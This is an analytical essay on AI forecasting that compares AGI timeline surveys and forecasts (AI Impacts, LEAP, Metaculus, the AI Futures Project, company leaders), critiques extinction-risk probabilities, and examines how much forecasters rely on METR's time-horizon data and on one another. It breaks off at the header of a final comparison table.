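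Even researchers with no company to promote may be unrepresentative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. They think the effect is strongest among safety researchers, for whom giving a high estimate of the danger can become a way to show commitment. Forecasting has a similar problem, because many people take it up after becoming worried about AI.

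Selection affects sceptics too. Someone who thinks AI will develop slowly has little reason to spend years forecasting it, so the sceptics who speak up are an unusual group. Some have built careers on rival approaches to AI, and others have readers who expect scepticism from them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They think the burden of justifying estimates falls more heavily on people who want governments to restrict AI than on people who oppose restrictions. That argument is about who must persuade a government, so it gives a layperson no reason to examine the motives of only one side.

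Suspicion about motives can't replace the other checks. Ullian's count of failed rockets would have been just as good if he had disliked the Shuttle, because other people could repeat it. Forecasters' interests matter most when they ask people to accept a number on trust.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Forecasters also estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and readers have to take these estimates on trust more than most. Narayanan and Kapoor believe governments should not base policy on them, because neither past frequencies, theory, nor a forecaster's track record can justify them.

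Asteroids are an exception among threats to human survival because scientists can estimate the risk from smaller cases. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extend the pattern to impacts large enough to threaten civilisation, which nobody has observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Extinction from AI has no such series of smaller cases. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons reveals much about whether humans will lose control of an AI.

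The estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to choose, they would prefer the superforecasters' figures, but they point out that superforecasters earned that label by forecasting well on other kinds of question.

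Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the truth, while the other never goes below 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Forecasters are often scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that with this score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

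These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so either can win by luck. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough with the logarithmic score. A test using only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Such a test could therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in principle. The more serious obstacle is that nobody has hundreds of past events that resemble extinction from AI.

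### Replies from defenders of judgement

Some defenders of these probabilities start from the idea that a number can mean something without resting on frequencies. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that a probability expresses how likely someone thinks an event is, and need not show how much they know about it. People who refuse to give numbers still say that something is "unlikely", which is a vaguer judgement of the same kind. Knight's urn supports Alexander's point, since the man who knew only that it held two colours could still say 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They accept giving a probability to a unique event, but object to governments using numbers that nobody can justify.

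Tetlock, who found several reference classes for a Greek exit from the euro, has defended using past cases even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. His argument works for many political questions because the possible classes at least involve governments and negotiations. It is weaker for extinction from AI, where there is no good way to choose a class and the choice can change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

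Another defence is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader fairly objected beneath their essay that, if nobody can estimate this risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Doing nothing is also a decision, and it makes sense for a government only if the danger is small or the available remedies are worse. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. The reader asked whether such policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

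Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. But the average is usually what a reader wants. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the overall chance is about 1%, by the same formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments. Reporting 1% doesn't inflate the estimate, though readers would learn more from seeing both possibilities.

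Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts without waiting decades. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's answers, on the theory that the best way to predict them is to work out the truth. The method did as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one about Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when there is little evidence to find, because forecasters can start from the last published median, and the method would then reward them for agreeing.

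### From extinction to arrival dates

This argument is about extinction, and parts of it do not apply to AI timelines. The problem with tiny probabilities mostly disappears, because ordinary scoring works well for forecasts such as a 30% chance of AGI within five years. Observers could also survive to see whether the forecast came true. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting AI milestones is more achievable and more useful than forecasting extinction.

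AGI forecasters also partly lack frequencies and theory. They have years of data on test scores, computing power and spending, but no earlier arrivals of AGI. They also have no law for predicting how long a trend will last, whereas astronomers can use gravitation to predict where an asteroid will be. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a forecaster might learn to predict next year's test scores, because results arrive often enough to learn from. But nobody has had any practice at predicting AGI, so a forecaster who is good at predicting test scores may be little better than others at predicting when AGI will arrive.

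AI forecasts have to account for human choices, which asteroid estimates can leave out. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that an impact probability can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI forecasts have no similar starting point, because AI advances only when people develop it. The reader was writing about extinction, but the point applies equally to arrival dates. Two forecasters may give different years because they disagree about future investment or regulation, even if they expect the same progress from the same effort.

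Vague definitions are a bigger problem for forecasts of AI's arrival than for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. But the question defined human intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because AI can pass such exams without being able to replace the people who take them.

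## Who publishes dates for advanced AI, and do they forecast the same event?

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The poll was small, but the researchers who thought AGI already existed may have had a different event in mind from those who expected it later.

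Most of the dates that people quote come from a few sources. One is AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey. AI Impacts collected the answers for its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, gives the survey's main dates.

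The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a mathematical model and adjusts the results by judgement. The heads of AI companies also give dates in essays and interviews.

| Who forecasts | When | Event | Result | Method |
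|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Average of 1,714 answers |
| Researchers in the same survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Average of 774 answers |
| Researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same two events | 50% by 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations | Survey of 1,580 people |
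| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Median answer |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Median answer |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | About 1,800 users' forecasts, combined |
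| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 | About 1,900 users' forecasts, combined |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Mid-2026 | An AI that could replace the leading AI company's programmers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Model, adjusted by judgement |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Personal statement |
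| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 | Personal statement |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 | Personal statement |

### A program that replaces the programmers

The AI Futures Project forecasts the narrowest of these events, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". An AI meets this definition if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

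AI companies already use AI for most of their programming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that by November 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted. OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of work by AI agents for every workday of their own. These figures do not show that either company has an Automated Coder. Engineers who write a tenth of the code may still decide what to build and catch mistakes in the rest, so a company that lost them might be worse off than one that lost its AI. Nobody can observe which loss a company would prefer unless the company has to choose.

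The project therefore uses the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which is easier to estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, thinks AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He expects this gain to double every five months, and thinks AI will qualify as an Automated Coder when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

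The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though it believed this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own staff put the speed-up at about 4 times in April 2026. With the rest of Kokotajlo's figures unchanged, starting from 1.04 moves the date to 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to 2027.

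*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) covers a somewhat broader event, AI carrying out whole AI research projects. It reports that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long projects by mid-2028. This is close to Kokotajlo's date, but the events differ, because an AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be unable to choose a promising experiment.

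### What AGI has to be able to do

Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore only those aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

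A program that did all office work, including drafting contracts, auditing accounts and writing software, better than 19 out of 20 professionals would meet LEAP's definition of AGI once it was on sale. It would do so even if it cost three times as much as the people it could replace and could not control a robot. It would not be HLMI, because it would cost more than human workers and could not install the wiring in a house. A cheaper program that could only write software might still be an Automated Coder, but it would be neither AGI nor HLMI.

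The office program would also fail Metaculus's test for the first general AI system, because the test includes assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Metaculus uses fixed tests so that users can tell whether a forecast came true.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the LEAP results describes AGI in two ways. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The office program might not meet that definition, since one professional in 20 outperforms it. Someone who read only the footnote would think the panel had forecast a harder event than it did.

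Comparing definitions can also reveal real disagreements. A system that did every task better and more cheaply than people would have all the abilities that LEAP requires, so HLMI should not come before such a system. Yet the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI even assuming it arrives this century. Putting a system on sale and convincing a panel might account for a few years of that gap, but probably not all of it. The two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions hide part of that disagreement.

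### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the "full automation of labor". They defined full automation as the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

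The researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) by 2047, but of full automation (all occupations) only by 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than 60 years, so it was not peculiar to one sample.

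Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered about occupations may have allowed for a war or some other catastrophe. This probably explains little of the gap, which already appears in the early years. The researchers surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 but full automation a 10% chance only by 2037, and few of them can have thought that science would probably break down so soon.

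The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case may well choose a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they answer the HLMI question.

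Grace and colleagues also wonder whether people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that people named as the last to be automated are evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If physical work had been the main obstacle, we would expect more people to have named plumbers or electricians. These answers also conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that programming will be among the first kinds of work to be automated.

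The last explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction and gave the year they expected machines to actually replace everyone. Even specialists can read the question this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, states that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording.

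Still, the delay between feasibility and adoption would have to be very long to account for 69 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that point. Replacing every worker in every occupation would take longer, but judging by Alexander's figures, slow adoption probably explains only part of the 69 years.

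In the newest survey, the 50% dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between them has shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. According to Portfolio, the survey team still does not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them would be reasonable if the questions are two ways of asking about one event, but if respondents understood them as asking about two different events, the combined date would not be a forecast of either event.

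### The form of the question and the people who answer

The forecast date for HLMI also depends on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, or about 2057.

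All respondents saw the same definition of HLMI, but they were randomly assigned different versions of the question. Earlier surveys had also found that answers differed between versions. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. Its date of 2047 therefore falls between two quite different results.

The forecasts also depend on who answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. For the newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Such a low response rate could bias the results substantially if people with strong views are more likely to reply. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which is some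 reassurance about the method. But staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

### An 80% chance, and a date if it happens

LEAP asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050.

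The median year in the institute's post depends on a condition that makes a considerable difference. The post states the condition in its text but leaves it out of the heading, so a reader could easily conclude that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050.

Imagine 100 possible futures. In 80 of them the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of those 80 reach that point by 2050, which makes 40 futures out of 100, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation works for the other years that the experts gave:

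| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires 50 of the 80 futures, or 62.5% of them. The unconditional 50% date is therefore the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. That year must lie between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those two points puts it at about 2057. This figure is only rough for the panel because the institute took the median of each answer separately, so the person who said 80% may not be the one who said 2050.

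The AI Impacts dates do not assume that the event will ever happen, so they are better compared with LEAP's converted date of about 2057 than with its original 2050. The newest survey's date is about 2042, roughly 15 years earlier. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with the 2023 survey's 2047 would make two large groups of experts seem to nearly agree.

The other 20% includes the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that it arrives after 2100, and that it arrives earlier but most of the panel refuses to call it AGI. A panelist has to predict other people's opinions as well as what AI will be able to do.

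In an earlier LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would say that each description came closest to reality. On average they expected 23% to choose rapid progress, which the institute mistakenly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A pollster who is certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote does not give that candidate a 23% chance of winning. Readers pointed out the problem in 2025, and the institute corrected its wording.

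### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on a different condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, without, for example, governments slowing it down. The project made this clear only in its mid-2026 update. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, while some of its researchers were assuming there would be none.

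The condition matters because a slowdown is a real possibility. The Greek site Insider.gr, summarizing a September 2026 Bloomberg article, reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace. If companies do slow down and no Automated Coder appears by 2030, the project's forecast will not have been wrong. To predict what will actually happen, people would also have to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

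Company heads rarely state conditions for their own forecasts, and even forecasts with a date can be impossible to check. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but he named no test for whether he was right.

After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. These failures rule it out as HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task. Brockman would have to define AGI before we could tell whether they also rule it out as AGI in his sense.

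### One asteroid on one day

The three asteroid centres did not face these difficulties with 2024 YR4, because they all estimated the chance that the same known object would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They did not need to agree on a definition of a collision or have a panel decide whether one had happened.

The asteroid centres would have had a similar problem if one had published the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth and another the chance of it hitting the Moon. In early 2026, before the last Webb observations, those chances were zero and about 4%. The difference would not have meant that the centres disagreed, and if both numbers had happened to be 4%, the match would have been no reason to trust either.

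Many comparisons between AI forecasts compare dates for different events. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI is August 2028, and Kokotajlo's figures give an Automated Coder in spring 2028. The dates are only a few months apart, but a system could pass Metaculus's tests without being able to replace a single programmer. Either forecast could be badly wrong and the other still right, so the similar dates give a layperson little reason to believe either one.

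Agreement counts as support only if different groups answer the same question. HLMI comes closest to a shared question, because other people have used the term too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals worried about the technology. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance by 2042.

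## How far do AI forecasters rely on one another and on the same data?

On 5 November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

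Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

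The several forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 in the same week had all read one report, so they did not each have a separate reason for the change. If METR's estimate is wrong, their new dates are probably wrong too. The same problem can arise when forecasters share data, theory, methods or people.

### One measurement behind many forecasts

METR's most widely used data are its time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's staff collect tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. They pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

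p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

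The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If forecasters can decide how long a task an AI must manage before it could replace a programmer, they can extend this trend to get a date.

Many AI forecasters have relied on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project originally used them to set how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. Thomas Kwa then simplified that model for METR and got about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* took the faster growth in METR's newer data as a sign that AGI might be about three years away. Epoch AI takes the time horizons it lists directly from METR, so matching figures on the two sites come from a single measurement.

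### What an error in METR's data would do

METR has already corrected one mistake that affected everyone who used its figures. Until 3 March 2026, a setting in its software made all the fitted curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). This tended to understate the horizons of weak models and overstate those of strong ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

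That mistake had little effect on forecasts. If horizons double every four months, they take five or six weeks to make up a 20% loss, so a date that relied on the old figure would be that much later.

A mistake about the rate of growth matters more. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. To reach 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work, it would have to double 3.8 times. That would take 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 27 months if it doubles every seven.

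One of the researchers behind the measure argues in a note on its limits (METR, 2026) that even fairly large errors in the human times would hardly change the long-run trend, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. But the note also reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The recent acceleration, which makes forecasters' dates earlier, is therefore less certain than the long-run trend.

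A few tasks can also have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell.

When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects measurement noise.

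METR was running out of hard tasks by 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. When a model can do nearly all of the tasks, the estimated task length at which it would fail half the time depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Two forecasters who start from the same 20-hour estimate may therefore agree closely even though that estimate is unreliable.

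METR released a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

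The worst error that forecasters could share is assuming that success at METR's tasks means success at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths forecast from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

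Part of this gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Forecasters who treated METR's horizons as a measure of real work could all be too early by that much. Comparing their forecasts with one another would not reveal this error, but the companies' data can because they come from different tasks.

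### Three methods and one forecaster

The AI Futures Project has tried to rely less on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or how sharply the trend will bend upwards. According to METR's note on limitations, changing just the number for how sharply the trend bends in the project's model can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

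In August 2026 the project therefore added two other inputs. One is coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers and is the basis for Kokotajlo's date of spring 2028. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company. The researchers relate past revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. They then guess how much a company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and calculate when its AI will be good enough to earn that much.

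Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date "independently", which made him somewhat more confident. Revenue does add separate evidence, because errors in timing METR's tasks don't affect what customers pay. But Kokotajlo chose the main numbers for all three methods himself. The researchers concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

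The three methods also share a model of AI progress. Each method sets how capable an Automated Coder must be, and the shared model then calculates when AI will reach that level. If the model's rate of progress is too fast, all three dates will be too early. A better test would have a different person choose the numbers for each method without seeing the others' results.

### Whom forecasters follow

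Other researchers' views also influenced Kokotajlo's coding forecast. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested to him that the gain from AI was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers he respects, thought the doubling was slower. With the surveys' figure, his forecast would have been autumn 2027 instead of spring 2028, about six months earlier. Because he explained this, readers can avoid counting Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions twice.

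*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks all forecasters to say whose views they are relying on. It warns that people may be treating one another's dates as separate opinions when everything they know comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". A commenter recalls asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected a particular advance soon. They had heard it from clever people they trusted, some of whom had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, but the people repeating him had added no evidence of their own.

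In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, answered a survey that asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the other answers. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers also tried counting Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one group, because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

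Anyone could take part, so the 91 may not have been typical even of those two websites. The organisers did not ask how much weight people gave to each name. Nor is it clear what people meant when they named themselves. One reader of the results suspected that they had mostly absorbed the opinions of people around them. The survey is also four years old. Its respondents mostly read forecasts rather than making them, so it can't show how far the leading forecasters followed one another.

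Several of those people are still active in the field. Cotra now works at METR, and Christiano published new predictions after METR's November report. Nikola Jurkovic has forecast AGI with the AI Futures Project and also worked on METR's measurements. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment, among others, for comments or discussion.

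Contact like this can be useful if people test one another's arguments, as Wright's Iris did with Jill's. The Redwood author talked to people who forecast early dates but did not simply copy them, and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. But when a few people read one another's drafts, they may all overlook an objection that an outsider would have raised.

Some forecasters try to limit their reliance on one another by keeping two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. One forecaster, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, usually publishes a figure closer to the first estimate to avoid a cascade of people deferring to one another. They admit that the two are hard to separate, because their own views came partly from talking to many people.

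### Forecasts that move together

In April 2026 a LessWrong user compiled the forecasts of people who had given dates for AGI at least twice. Everyone on the list who had revised their forecast since January had moved it earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

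This is unlikely to be chance. If eight people revised their dates separately, and each was as likely to go later as earlier, all eight would go earlier only once in 256 times. But they could have moved together because they saw the same evidence or because they influenced one another, and the shared direction doesn't show which. The list may also exaggerate the agreement, since people who hadn't changed their minds had no revision to publish.

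There was new evidence. METR published its larger set of tasks in January, and in February it added Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model it had measured by then. Forecasters had also changed direction before, when Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved to later dates during 2025. If they had only copied one another, they would have had no reason to change direction, so at least one of them was probably responding to events.

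Some forecasters also influenced others. The person who compiled the list wrote that other people's past revisions were a reason to revise now. That can be sensible for someone who knows less than the others, but if the others then count this revision as another expert's opinion, they are counting their own evidence twice.

METR's November report had an identifiable effect on many forecasts, but it is hard to separate the effect of its evidence from METR's influence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outside forecasters had to trust METR's judgement. They were therefore deferring to the same three or so people, whether or not they copied one another.

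The report also surprised people who knew the subject well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR just confirmed what its circle already believed. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months, so the others should have changed their forecasts sooner.

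An experiment could test whether forecasts shift together because forecasters influence one another or because they see the same evidence. Organisers would give every forecaster the same new evidence and show a random half of them the other forecasters' current forecasts. If the dates in that half ended up closer together than in the other half, the difference would measure mutual influence. If the dates moved equally far and were equally spread out in both halves, the evidence would explain the shift. Without an experiment, it would help to have dated records of what each forecaster believed before reading a report, and after reading it but before discussing it with anyone.

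### Forecasters with less in common

The AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence that not everyone relies on METR. Researchers answered the newest one in December 2024, three months before METR introduced time horizons, so their date of 2042 for machines that can do every task can't contain an error from METR's data. But they had seen the same news as everyone else. Respondents' dates became much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between the two. Thousands of people who had never met could all have overreacted to it.

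The main sources of AI dates overlap to different degrees. Some of these overlaps are only likely, because few forecasters list everything they used:

| Sources | What they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
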